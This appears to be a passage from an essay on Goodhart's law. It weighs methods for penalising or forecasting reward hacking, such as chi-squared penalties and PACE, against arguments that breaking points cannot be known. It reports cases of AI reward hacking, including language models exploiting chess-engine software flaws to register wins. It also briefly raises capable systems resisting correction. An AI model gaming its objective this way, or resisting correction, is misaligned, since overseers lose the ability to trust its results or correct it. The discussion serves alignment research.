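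They prove that optimising M minus a suitable penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in G, and that a higher r allows a weaker penalty. Their penalty uses the χ² divergence, which is calculated by squaring the change in each outcome's probability, dividing by the original probability, and adding up the results. It penalises exploiting very rare outcomes much more heavily than KL distance does. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, raising the probability of answers that score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred gives a KL distance of about 0.15 but a χ² divergence of about 100,000.

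A simple inequality shows how a correlation can support a guarantee. Let m be the rise in M, and measure M and G in standard deviations under current behaviour. Then

gain in G ≥ r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²).

Suppose r is 0.6 and χ² is 1. If M rises by 0.9, G must rise by at least 0.19. If M rises by only 0.7, the lower bound drops to −0.15, so G is no longer guaranteed to rise. This is because more of the change in behaviour was unrelated to M and might have damaged G. The geometry is the same as in the stopping rule, with r as the cosine of θ.

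Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose regulation, and on a language model. It prevented reward hacking in all four. But a worst-case guarantee doesn't forecast how much good a measure will probably do, which a ministry also wants to know when deciding whether the measure is worth using.

### How PACE makes a forecast

Choi and colleagues try to predict the gain itself before optimisation begins. For their method, PACE (Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion), they assume that optimisation multiplies each option's share by e^(tM) and then rescales the shares to add up to one. A larger t means stronger optimisation. For the ministry, this would mean gradually moving money towards the higher-scoring of its existing programmes.

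When t is small, average G changes in proportion to t, while d grows in proportion to t². The first-order gain is therefore proportional to √d, and the next correction is proportional to d:

gain in G ≈ A√d + Bd.

The average human rating plays the role of G. Let g be an option's rating minus the average over all options, and let Z be its proxy score, measured in standard deviations from the mean score. Then

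A = √2 × E[g × Z], and

B = E[g × Z²] − (2/3) × E[g × Z] × E[Z³].

A equals √2 times the correlation between proxy and ratings, times the standard deviation of the ratings. It measures how much the first small step will help. B measures how the curve bends after that. Its first term is negative when options with extreme scores, whether high or low, have below-average ratings. Its second term corrects for lopsided scores. If the proxy has a long upper tail, for example, the same d produces a smaller shift towards high-scoring options.

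To estimate A and B, a forecaster replaces the expectations with averages over a sample of options that at least two people have rated. If the proxy is a human rating, M is one person's rating and G is the average of the others' ratings, so that no one person's quirks can affect both M and G. If the proxy is a computer model, M is the model's score and G is the average of all the human ratings.

For example, suppose a third of programmes score −1 on the proxy and have an average human rating of 2, a third score 0 and average 4, and a third score 1 and average 4.5. Then A is about 1.44 and B is −0.25. At d = 0.1, PACE forecasts a gain of 0.431, and the exact gain is 0.426.

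With A = 0.4 and B = −0.3, the forecast at d = 0.1 is 0.4 × 0.316 − 0.3 × 0.1, or about 0.096. The formula peaks at d ≈ 0.44, but that peak is not a forecast of the breaking point, because A and B describe only the curve's slope and bend at the start. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve has the same form, but they fitted its coefficients to the whole curve after optimising. Choi and colleagues checked their main forecasts up to d = 0.1, and PACE makes no forecast at 0.44.

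The example with three groups of programmes shows how misleading the peak can be. The formula peaks at d ≈ 8.3, but d can't exceed 1.1 even if all the money goes to the top third. G never falls, because the top scorers are the best programmes. B is negative only because the improvement from the middle group to the top is smaller than from the bottom to the middle.

### How accurate the forecasts were

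Choi and colleagues tested PACE on existing collections of human ratings. One contains 1,600 article summaries, which three experts and five crowdworkers rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The others contain translations and stories. In most tests one person's ratings served as the proxy, but in one it was GPT-4o's scores for the summaries.

For each pairing of a proxy with a human target, they estimated A and B from a random 30 per cent of the items and forecast the gain on the other 70 per cent. They repeated this for a total of 50 runs per pairing. The table gives the average size of the forecast error at d = 0.1. The rating scales differ, so the errors are comparable only within a row.

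| Material and proxy | Pairings | Actual gain | PACE error | Error using A alone | Error using reliability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human | 32 | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Translations, human | 141 | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 | 0.623 |
| Stories, human | 10 | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o | 4 | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.151 |

PACE's error was therefore between 4 and 17 per cent of the actual gain. A forecast of no gain would have been wrong by the full amount in the third column.

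The last column comes from a formula that uses only how much the ratings and the proxy scores vary. It would work if the proxy's errors were unrelated to quality. On the GPT-4o scores, it was less accurate than a forecast of no gain. When Choi and colleagues shuffled a proxy's scores at random among the items, optimising it brought no gain, but the formula still predicted a large one. Consistent ratings are not enough for a reliable forecast, so the forecaster also has to check whether the proxy agrees with them item by item.

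Most of PACE's success came from A. B accounted for only 1 to 13 per cent of the size of a typical forecast, although including it reduced the error at d = 0.1 by 8 to 44 per cent. That reduction is an average, and PACE beat A alone on only 56 to 67 per cent of the individual splits across the four tests. Isotonic regression, a standard method, did about as well as PACE, but it cannot forecast a decline because it assumes that quality never falls as the score rises.

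B is also hard to estimate. For a quarter to a half of the splits, the data were compatible with a B of zero. When Choi and colleagues gave 1 per cent of the stories extremely high proxy scores, the new estimates of B were almost unrelated to the old ones (a correlation of −0.11). Rare large errors can therefore make the forecast unreliable as well as harm the outcome. More ratings help somewhat. Using two expert ratings per summary as the target instead of one reduced the average error in B from 0.062 to 0.043.

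The coefficients also do not carry over reliably from one kind of material to another. Forecasts of gains on stories had an error of 0.130 when they used coefficients estimated from summaries, compared with 0.017 when they used coefficients estimated from the stories themselves. A ministry could not safely use values of A and B estimated from another country's programmes.

### A test on a trained model

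Reweighting a fixed set of items is simpler than training a model, so Choi and colleagues also tried PACE on a 3-billion-parameter language model. They used a reward model to pick the best and worst of eight answers to each question, then trained the language model on 968 such pairs to prefer the better answer. In place of human raters, they used a second reward model that played no part in the training.

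They then took 32 existing answers to each of 200 new questions and calculated how far training had shifted the model's preferences among them. At an average d of 0.040, the shift raised the second model's average score by 0.021. Ideal selection using the first model's scores directly would have raised it by 0.042 at the same d. PACE's forecast was about 0.038, close to the ideal figure but almost twice what training achieved.

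A likely reason is that training also changes a model in ways unrelated to the proxy score. Gao and colleagues point out that such changes increase d without raising either the proxy or the gold score. The shortfall also made PACE look more accurate than it was. Its forecast was closer to the realised gain than the forecast from A alone, but only because a negative B happened to lower it. A alone was closer to the ideal gain, which is what PACE models. The experiment used no human ratings of the answers and no newly written answers, so it is weak evidence about ordinary training.

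### Whether gentle optimisation reveals what strong optimisation does

A KL distance of 0.1 is very small. If programme scores follow a bell curve, it means giving a programme one standard deviation above average about 56 per cent more money than an average one. Even picking the better of two options usually exceeds this distance. Choi and colleagues calculated d for 2,101 cases of best-of-N selection, with N between 2 and 64, and only four were within the range they had checked. OpenAI reached a distance of 10 with reinforcement learning, which is a hundred times as far as 0.1.

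Their own data suggest that quality could fall beyond that range. When they shifted weight gently towards the summaries that GPT-4o scored highly, human-rated quality rose on all four dimensions. But on two of the four, people rated the summaries with GPT-4o's highest score below the average for the whole collection. The gains from the gentle shift alone gave no reason to expect this.

A sample of 300 programmes would probably miss an error that affects one programme in a thousand, and A and B would then not reflect it. PACE also assumes a fixed set of options, but a ministry's officials may respond to the measure by designing new programmes to exploit it, and nobody could have rated those programmes in advance.

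Gao and colleagues' successful prediction is the best reply to this objection, because it suggests that G's decline under optimisation can be smooth and regular enough to extrapolate. But they extrapolated from a d of about 6 to a d of 10, using a formula they had fitted to strongly optimised answers, which is much easier than extrapolating from 0.1. The geometry of the stopping rule is another reason for caution, because the path can turn sharply when it reaches a new face, and G's direction after the turn can't be predicted from the slope before it.

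Choi and colleagues describe PACE as "local and one-sided", meaning that it covers gentle optimisation of a fixed pool towards higher scores. They interpret a negative B as a sign that gains are starting to level off, not that they will reverse. They advise checking the range for each application rather than treating 0.1 as a universal limit. If a planned selection method falls outside that range, they recommend selecting more gently, testing the method directly or not using the proxy. A new proxy or human target requires new estimates.

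A ministry could get further by taking a small step, collecting new ratings and forecasting again. Each forecast would then cover only the next step, and the ministry would locate the breaking point by approaching it.

### Whether the ratings measure the good

The work described so far treats human ratings, or a model that imitates them, as the good itself. OpenAI acknowledges that human preferences can also fail to capture what matters, but sets the problem aside. Choi and colleagues likewise define their target as an average of human ratings rather than a hidden truth behind them, so they forecast how people will rate the results. Meta's checks had a similar limit because they treated outcomes such as revenue as the truth.

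The choice of raters can matter a great deal. Experts rated the consistency of the summaries 4.66 on average, while crowdworkers rated it 3.82. Choi and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in individual ratings came from real differences between summaries: 90 per cent among the experts and about 50 per cent among the crowdworkers, but only 23 per cent when they combined the two groups. Raters agreed far more within each group than across the two, so a forecast based on one group's ratings might not hold for the other's.

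Mistakes that all raters share are harder to detect. Suppose each rating equals G plus a bias b that everyone has, such as a liking for flattery. Then

A = √2 × [Cov(G, M) + Cov(b, M)] / (standard deviation of M).

If M has a standard deviation of 1, and its covariance is −0.1 with G and 0.3 with the bias b, then A is 0.28. PACE would correctly forecast that ratings will rise. But the true coefficient for G is −0.14, so people will be worse off from the first step. Adding raters removes individual quirks but does not change b. Asking each rater twice would not help either, because they would make the same mistake again.

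The ministry's assessors could share this kind of bias if they all judged programmes by interviewing participants at the end. A programme that left people cheerful but isolated would get high ratings from every assessor. A hedonist might accept those ratings if the cheerfulness lasted, but an objective-list theorist would want assessors to check whether the participants still had friends.

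## The view that the breaking point cannot be known beforehand

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Antoine Maier, Aude Maier and Tom David argue that the best anyone can do is find the breaking point by approaching it, so anyone who optimises a powerful AI system should set a limit before starting. Their subject is general-purpose AI, but most of their argument would apply equally to a ministry trying to raise a satisfaction score.

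### The argument step by step

1. An optimiser needs an explicit mathematical objective, M.
2. Nobody can write G as a formula, because what people want is vague, depends on context and leaves many unusual cases undecided. So M will differ from G.
3. Since nobody can write G down, nobody can know the tail of the gap, ξ = M − G.
4. Whether strong optimisation helps or harms depends mainly on how heavy that tail is compared with the tail of G.
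5. So nobody can tell in advance whether strong optimisation will do harm, or where the harm will begin.
6. The gap is unlikely to have the thinner tail, because it can grow along any of the many dimensions that M leaves unconstrained.
7. A capable AI system that has passed the breaking point may resist correction, which would make the damage irreversible.
8. Developers should therefore limit optimisation in advance.

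Maier, Maier and David are cautious about two of these steps. They call harm under strong optimisation only a "plausible default" and acknowledge that the results about tails hold for particular families of distributions.

The argument can hold even if people recognise welfare when they see it. A minister might be able to tell that someone has a good life, yet be unable to write a rule that covers every case, such as a programme that makes people content by lowering their ambitions.

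### Proxies that are wrong about a single state

Even if nobody can write G down, designers might be able to test whether M agrees with it. Cross and colleagues work out how strict such a test would have to be. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, each worth between 0 and 1. Designers deploy an agent if its scores differ from the true values in at most a fraction β of the states. A proxy is catastrophic if every sufficiently powerful optimiser that pursues it reduces G to the value of the worst state.

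Their railway junction has four states, one for each setting of its two switches.

| Switch settings | Result | G | A catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | No delay | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | Delay | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | Delay | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn | Crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

This proxy passes any test that allows disagreement on one state in four, and a powerful optimiser that pursues it will cause the crash. When no state is perfect, some catastrophic proxy passes the test if and only if β, the share of states on which the test allows disagreement, is at least 1 divided by the number of states. A test that excludes every catastrophic proxy must therefore allow no disagreement on any state.

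With only four states, a simpler check would reveal the problem, because the correlation between M and G is slightly negative (about −0.13). But a junction with twenty switches has more than a million settings. A single false score among them would barely affect the correlation, and a test could exclude it only if the allowed error rate were below one in a million.

Perfect states offer some protection against catastrophic proxies. No score can exceed 1, so a false score can at most tie with that of a perfect state. A catastrophic proxy must therefore also underrate every perfect state. If a tenth of all states were perfect, and the rest were not all equally good, a test that allowed errors on at most 10 per cent of states would exclude every catastrophic proxy. The outcome could still be terrible, because a proxy might give both a crash and a perfect state a score of 1, and the optimiser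 could then choose either.

Perfect states don't protect against thin spikes, because Cross and colleagues' test for continuous worlds ignores small errors. A proxy can score every perfect state 0.99 and still spike to 1 at the worst state. Designers could exclude this proxy by checking the worst state, but they would have to know which state that was, and another proxy could still lead to a state almost as bad.

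### Counting everything with the wrong weights

Cross and colleagues also study measures that count every feature but trade them off at the wrong rates, a case Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't cover. For example, a restaurant's AI agent might count both meals served and customer satisfaction but give satisfaction too little weight, so it buys the cheapest ingredients and serves as many meals as possible to customers who dislike the food.

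Maximizing any such measure leads to the frontier, the set of states in which nobody can raise one feature without lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the feasible states are bounded, maximizing some measure of this kind will reduce G to a given level or lower if and only if G is that low in some frontier state.

Neth's example of happiness x and beauty y shows how wrong the weights have to be before G falls substantially. Suppose the planner maximises x + wy. The correct weight, w = 1, gives the best feasible G, 6.64. With a weight of one half, G is 6.47, a loss of less than 3 per cent. With a weight of one tenth, G is 5.05. With a weight of one twentieth, the planner eliminates beauty and G is 4.25, the same as if the measure had omitted beauty.

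The worst frontier state in this example also has a G of 4.25, so a society that starts at (2, 2), where G is 4, will end up better off under full optimisation of any measure that rises with both features. A forecaster could rule out harm without knowing the measure's weights, but would need to know something about G along the frontier. Optimisation could drive G to its lowest feasible value only if the worst state were on the frontier, which Cross and colleagues consider possible but not very natural.

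### How rare safe proxies are

A designer whose proxy had no breaking point wouldn't need to locate one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when such proxies exist by comparing policies, which are complete rules for how to act. A proxy is hackable if, for some pair of policies, one scores higher on M and the other scores higher on G. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising M can never lower G.

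They illustrate the idea with a robot that chooses which rooms to clean. The numbers give the value of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order.

| True values | Values in the proxy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Hackable: the attic outscores the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable: the attic and bedroom together outscore the kitchen |

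The proxy in the first row is safe even though it omits the kitchen, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms. But this holds only if the robot must either always clean a room or never clean it. If it can also clean a room with some probability, the same proxy is hackable. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1.

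Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Suppose the available policies include every small variation on at least one policy. Then, unless M or G is the same for every policy, M is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as G does. This is because, if M and G rise fastest in different directions, some small change raises M and lowers G. Limiting the choice to policies that score close to the maximum does not help, because those policies also include small variations.

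Skalse and colleagues show that for almost any finite list of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to G. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) closes a small gap in this result by adding a condition that rules out lists whose policies differ along only one line. But to find such a proxy, a designer would need to know a good deal about how G ranks the policies.

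*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar result for planners who know G exactly but have an imperfect model of how their actions affect the world. If every small variation of a policy is available, two models that rank policies differently will reverse the order of some pair, unless one of them makes all policies look equally good. Here, even limiting the choice to a finite list of policies does not guarantee in general that a safe but different model exists. A ministry with a perfect measure of welfare could therefore still choose badly if it misjudged the effects of debt relief. The theory does give a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of safety holds.

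Hackability is a poor predictor of whether hacking will occur. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict", because it counts policies that an optimiser is unlikely to find. A robot learning to wash dishes will not find a solution to climate change, so it doesn't matter that the dishwashing score would undervalue one. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. Since nearly every proxy is hackable, hackability can't explain why hacking didn't occur in the other four.

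### Whether value is fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a much broader claim in the essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), arguing that a future not shaped in detail by human values "will contain almost nothing of worth". The essay imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, and so replays a single excellent experience forever. Another mind seeks the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but doesn't care whether it discovers anything or has a friend. A third makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky claims that more than one kind of omission could destroy all value, not that every omission would.

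In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) looks for a formal argument behind such examples and finds that extremal failure comes closest. If two value systems agree about familiar situations, but the agreement breaks down completely in the far larger space that a powerful optimiser searches, a state with the highest possible M is no better on average than a state picked at random. Most random arrangements of matter are worth almost nothing to people. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because it doesn't explain when or why the agreement breaks down.

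Katja Grace, whose objection Carlsmith reports, points out that Yudkowsky's minds differ from people in very specific ways. Each lacks an entire component of value. Neth's example suggests why this matters, because removing beauty from the measure reduced value by 2.40, while halving its weight reduced value by only 0.17. Elsewhere Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that if someone began to mutate an exact specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the result would fall rapidly, but the three examples do not support that claim.

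Carlsmith doubts the argument because it applies just as well to differences between people. Two hedonists with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure would each find the other's ideal future nearly worthless. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or life in a machine that supplied pleasant illusions. By Yudkowsky's standard, their values would ruin the future. One could reply that people would agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith considers that a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended.

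Carlsmith expects that many people, given complete control of the future, would produce something far better than a worthless universe. If so, some differences in values would not ruin the future, and anyone making the fragility argument has to specify which ones would. Yudkowsky could answer that nobody has ever observed a person with that much power. People with different values live together partly because none of them can reshape the world alone.

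### Learning about the gap without a formula

The weakest step in Maier, Maier and David's argument is inferring that we cannot know the gap's tail because we cannot write G down. The tail is how often large errors occur, and people can count these without a formula for welfare, as long as they can recognise a disaster. Suppose assessors examine 300 programmes, drawn at random from all those scoring above 8, and find no disasters. They can then be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 programmes at that level are disasters.

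Kwa and colleagues learned something about the gap without judging any cases, because the scores of their two reward models were mostly light-tailed. The measure M is the sum of the good G and the gap ξ, so a heavy tail in either would normally show up in M. The only exception is if extreme values of G and ξ cancelled each other out, which they consider unusual.

Pessimists have several good replies. Cancellation would happen if some options were catastrophes with ordinary scores, a possibility that El-Mhamdi and Hoang take seriously. Kwa and colleagues could search only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible texts, so they can't rule out extreme scores elsewhere. They also suggest that future AI systems may learn from rewards with heavier tails, such as financial profits. Light tails guarantee success only if the errors are independent of the good, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that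 they are.

The assessors' sample provides little evidence about programmes scoring above 9 if hardly any of the 300 scored that high. It could also miss disasters much rarer than 1 in 100, which an AI system that searches millions of options could find. So calling the tail "inaccessible" is too strong, but people can learn about it reliably only in the range they have examined.

Maier, Maier and David's claim that the gap is unlikely to have the thinner tail is a judgement that no theorem supports. A measure can be wrong along many dimensions without having a heavy-tailed gap, because independent, light-tailed errors that simply add up have a light-tailed sum. A pessimist could reply that errors in welfare often multiply, as when bad housing makes an untreated illness worse, and that multiplication can produce heavy tails.

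### From a possible disaster to a likely one

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Estimating that likelihood requires an assumption about which errors training tends to make.

Suppose the railway agent is wrong about exactly one of the four settings, chosen at random, and gives it a random score between 0 and 1. An optimiser will still choose the best setting 75 per cent of the time and cause the crash only 2.5 per cent of the time.

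The odds get much worse as the number of options grows. Suppose there are twenty switches, no setting is worth more than 0.9, and the agent gives random scores to one setting in a thousand. About a thousand settings then have random scores, and about a hundred of those score above 0.9. A strong optimiser will almost certainly choose one of the hundred, and on average its choice will be no better than a setting picked at random. The fragility argument predicts this breakdown, which occurs even though the agent scores 99.9 per cent of settings correctly.

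The calculation assumes that errors are scattered at random, but a trained model usually makes similar errors in similar situations. Cross and colleagues expect that, under a strict test, the most natural proxies would be well aligned with human values. They cite evidence that trained models tend towards simple functions, and a score that matches G everywhere except at one disaster may not be simple. But they point out that this doesn't yield a probability. Simplicity depends on the language used to describe the functions, and nobody has established which language corresponds to a given training process.

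Pessimists can also point to cases where stronger optimisation produced new behaviour. Skalse and colleagues describe a simulated running animal that learned to cartwheel, and scored so far above all earlier attempts that it broke the simulator. They also cite experiments in which G rose along with M for a while, then suddenly collapsed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* gives the example of language models told to beat a chess engine. Once they inferred that they couldn't win legally, they often exploited flaws in the software to register a win. Tests against weak opponents might never have revealed this, because the models wouldn't have needed to cheat.

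### How much a forecaster must know about the good

The demand for a limit creates a difficulty for the strongest version of the argument, that people can know nothing about where the breaking point lies. If that were true, they couldn't know that any particular limit was low enough, and only a ban on optimisation would be certain to avoid harm. Choosing a sensible limit therefore requires some knowledge of the gap. Maier, Maier and David could reply that a limit makes harm less likely even if nobody can prove it safe. That is a reasonable defence of caution, but they would have to give up the claim that the gap is completely unknowable.

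The dispute is therefore about how much someone must know about the good to predict failure, which depends on what they are trying to predict. Predicting that full optimisation will do harm may require only a comparison between today's society and one without friendship. Finding a level of optimisation that is certainly safe can require only an upper limit on the angle between M and G, at least in the model behind the stopping rule described earlier. Locating the breaking point requires knowing how G changes along the whole path, including in conditions that nobody has experienced. The pessimists have a strong case against that last forecast, but being unable to write G down doesn't rule out the other two.

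They can still question whether people's judgements are reliable enough for those easier forecasts. An upper limit on the angle is useless if the experts who supply it are wrong, and people may misjudge a society very unlike their own. *Take Goodhart Seriously* also raises a deeper doubt, because experiments have found that people's preferences are systematically inconsistent. If even one person rarely has a coherent G, a forecaster may have no definite good to compare the measure with.

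## Whether there is a definite good to diverge from

The gap ξ = M − G is a definite quantity only if G is. If welfare depends on what people want, inconsistent preferences cast doubt on whether G is definite. A hedonist can ignore the inconsistency, because how much pleasure people feel doesn't depend on what they prefer. But welfare economics and most work on aligning AI with human values rely on preferences, so for many real measures it is unclear what divergence a forecast would predict.

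### Concepts with an exact definition

John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* takes the most optimistic view. It argues that some concepts have a "True Name", a mathematical definition that keeps working however hard anyone optimises for it. On this view, if a measure fails when optimised, people have picked the wrong formula and should look for the right one.

In the example, an engineer wants to stop an electronic device from leaking secrets by radio, and checks that the radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside the device. But correlation detects only straight-line relationships. Suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio emits its square. The correlation is zero, yet an eavesdropper can tell whether the internal signal was 0. In Wentworth's version, an adversary extracts the secrets using more complicated statistics.

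The engineer should have required zero mutual information. For an internal signal x and a radio signal y, this is

I = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))],

where p is a probability and the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero only if x and y are independent, and then no way of analysing y can improve a guess about x. For the squared signal it is about 0.92 bits, so this test would have revealed the leak. The definition withstands pressure because it already covers every analysis an adversary might try. It covers only the radio, though. An adversary could still measure the device's heat, so the engineer also needs to have defined the right thing.

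For welfare, success would be a formula that a government with unlimited power could maximise without making people regret it. Wentworth suggests two ways to recognise such a formula. First, it should turn up in many places, so that researchers studying illness and researchers studying friendship would arrive at it independently. Second, researchers should be able to show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the formula has the other properties people expect of welfare.

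The second test is much harder to apply to welfare than to secrecy, because hedonists and objective-list theorists disagree about which properties to expect. Wentworth writes of the true name of human values only "insofar as such a thing exists", and suggests looking instead for a pointer, something a machine could use to work out the definition. An efficient market provides such a pointer for nails, since it rewards people for making useful ones even though nobody has written down what makes a nail useful.

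Competition and reputation solved the nail problem long before economists had a mathematical theory of either. Wentworth is not much reassured by this, because people also got markets and encryption wrong many times, often disastrously, and without a theory they couldn't tell which parts were essential.

If someone found the true name of welfare, meaning its exact formal definition, there would be no divergence to predict. Until then, this view supports only a general warning that ordinary formulas fail when optimized hard enough. Mutual information refutes the common belief that every formula is an imperfect proxy, but it is weak evidence that welfare also has an exact definition.

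### Several models of the same person

Charlie Steiner thinks the search for true values is a mistake. *Goodhart*, the last essay in Steiner's series on AI that learns human values, starts from the fact that people are physical systems. To infer what someone wants, an observer has to choose a model of that person and their surroundings, and even complete knowledge of the person's brain wouldn't determine which model to choose.

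Behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann. An observer who sees only what people do, and favours simple explanations, can't rule out that people systematically choose whatever satisfies their preferences least. Everyone rejects that explanation, but they do so because of what they already believe about people.

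Steiner then argues that several models can be acceptable descriptions of the same person, rather than rival guesses about a hidden fact. The models mostly match in familiar situations and differ in strange ones, so each is reliable only within a limited range.

This lets Steiner restate Goodhart's law without referring to true values. Steiner compares one model of what people want with the other reasonable models, whereas the usual version compares a proxy with the true good. In Steiner's version, a measure diverges when optimising it leads to outcomes that the other models rate badly, or to situations that no model of human preferences fits any longer.

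In easy cases the restatement changes nothing. If trainers reward dolphins for each piece of rubbish they bring from the pool, and the dolphins start tearing the rubbish into smaller pieces, every sensible model of the trainers implies that they wanted a clean pool. In harder cases the restatement draws attention to other kinds of bad behaviour. An AI system might model people, or settle a conflict between models of them, in a way they object to.

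Suppose the ministry has ten models of what residents want, all of which fit the evidence. Nine give a new programme 2 out of 10, and the tenth, which is unreliable in unusual conditions, gives it 100. The average is 11.8, so the new programme ranks above one that all ten models rate at 9. Averaging would make sense if one of the ten models were correct and the ministry had no idea which. If they are all partial descriptions, the ministry can give more weight to the lower scores, and most residents would probably want it to.

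On this view, the breaking point becomes a range. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, a planner starts from (3, 3) and maximises happiness. If three models value a unit of beauty at 1, 1/2 and 1/4 of a unit of happiness, their breaking points are at a happiness of about 3.6, 3.7 and 4.0. More happiness is an improvement under all three models below 3.6 and a loss under all three above 4.0. A forecaster can calculate both limits without deciding which model is right. This is an advantage over comparing M with an unknown G, because the forecaster has all the models.

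However, agreement between models may not be enough to establish what is good for people. If people have learned to want very little, every good model of their preferences will rate very little as enough for them. An objective-list theorist could accept everything Steiner believes about brains and still say that those people are badly off. The argument shows that inferring preferences requires choices, but not that nothing is good for people independently of those choices.

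The view is also circular, because an AI system needs a model of people to learn how they want it to model them. Steiner accepts this. A commenter on the essay raised the more practical problem that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past. A rule of staying where the models agree then gives no guidance. Steiner concedes that avoiding unfamiliar territory could hold back anyone with ambitious plans, but doubts that wonderful outcomes lie where all the models disagree.

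### Goods that a proxy underrates

Stuart Armstrong shows that expecting harm already requires some knowledge of what is good. In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, he takes any good G that a proxy M eventually damages and constructs a mirror image of it:

G′ = 2M − G.

The gap between M and G′ is M − G′ = −(M − G) = −ξ, so the proxy underestimates G′ by exactly as much as it overestimates G. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

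| Proxy M | Good G | Mirrored good G′ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 18 | 22 |
| 30 | 20 | 40 |
| 40 | 12 | 68 |

Maximising M produces a shortfall in both cases, because maximising either good directly would raise it more. But maximising M harms only G. Once G starts to fall, G′ rises more than twice as fast as M. Someone who has seen only the first row can't tell which of the two goods M stands for, so anyone who expects harm needs some other reason to think that welfare resembles G.

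Armstrong offers a more natural example, a government that cares about average welfare but maximises the welfare of the worst-off person. If the worst-off person's welfare rises without limit, the average must rise too. But when resources are limited, raising the worst-off person's welfare can lower the average. For example, changing two people's welfare levels from 2 and 10 to 3 and 3 halves the average.

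Several commenters objected that the mirrored good is a trick. If G is human flourishing and M is GDP, then G′ is twice GDP minus human flourishing, which nobody cares about. Armstrong answered that the algebra is symmetrical, since G is also 2M − G′. The commenters are right that G and G′ are not equally plausible as accounts of what matters, but Armstrong's point is that judging one more plausible than the other takes knowledge of human values.

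One of the replies gives a general reason to expect failure. A powerful optimiser takes the world far outside the conditions in which M and G were correlated, and their past correlation is no reason to expect them to correlate in the new conditions. Unless something else connects the two, G should drift back to its average. GDP and flourishing have no such connection. Physics, by contrast, connects an object's mass to the number of protons and neutrons in it, so someone could increase the mass enormously before the relationship failed, perhaps when the object became a black hole. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 conference talk, also argues that correlation doesn't show whether a proxy will keep working under pressure. It proposes testing this with causal models of feedback systems, such as the governor on a steam engine.

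The reply supports a prediction of harm only if G starts above its average. In a society so miserable that most changes would be improvements, drifting back to the average would help. A forecaster who expects harm is therefore assuming something about G, namely that people's lives are already better than they would be under conditions chosen without regard to welfare. That assumption is easy to believe and requires much less knowledge than a formula for G would.

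### Making use of the expectation of failure

If people know something about the gap between a proxy and the good it stands for, an optimiser could use that knowledge. Armstrong works out the simplest case in *All I know is Goodhart*, where the only information is that maximising the proxy does harm.

Suppose an AI system knows M but not ξ, and considers every possible gap exactly as likely as its opposite. The errors cancel, so the expected value of G is just M, and the system maximises M blindly. Now its designers tell it that the policy with the highest M, written *, is worse for people than a default policy, written 0. Since G = M − ξ, the statement G(0) > G(*) means that

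ξ(*) − ξ(0) > M(*) − M(0).

The gap has to grow by more than the proxy does. This excludes at least half the possibilities, because if some gap meets the condition, its opposite can't. A more powerful optimiser also makes the condition stricter, since it can reach a higher M.

For example, let M and ξ both be 0 under the default. Under full optimisation, M is 10 and ξ is equally likely to be −12, −4, 4 or 12. The expected good is 10, so the system chooses full optimisation. Once it learns that full optimisation is worse than the default, only a gap of 12 remains possible. The good would then be −2, so the system rejects that policy.

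A system warned about the highest-scoring policy may choose another bad one, as a commenter pointed out. Suppose a very different policy scores 9.9, and its gap is unrelated to the gap at the maximum. The warning doesn't apply to that policy, so its expected good is still 9.9. The designers could warn the system against every policy that scores above some cutoff, but choosing the cutoff amounts to estimating the breaking point. They would do better if they knew that similar policies have similar gaps, because the warning would then extend to every policy near the maximum.

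Armstrong answers that people usually know much more than one fact, and that even knowing a measure can be manipulated in extreme circumstances is far better than knowing nothing. This gives forecasters a reason not to wait for a complete theory of welfare. Each fact about how a measure goes wrong rules out some possible gaps between the measure and the good it stands for, but how much it helps depends on what else the forecaster knows about the gap's structure.

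### Preferences as evidence

Armstrong represents the good as a single number in both arguments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that such a number exists even for one person, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values that they may be unable to weigh against each other.

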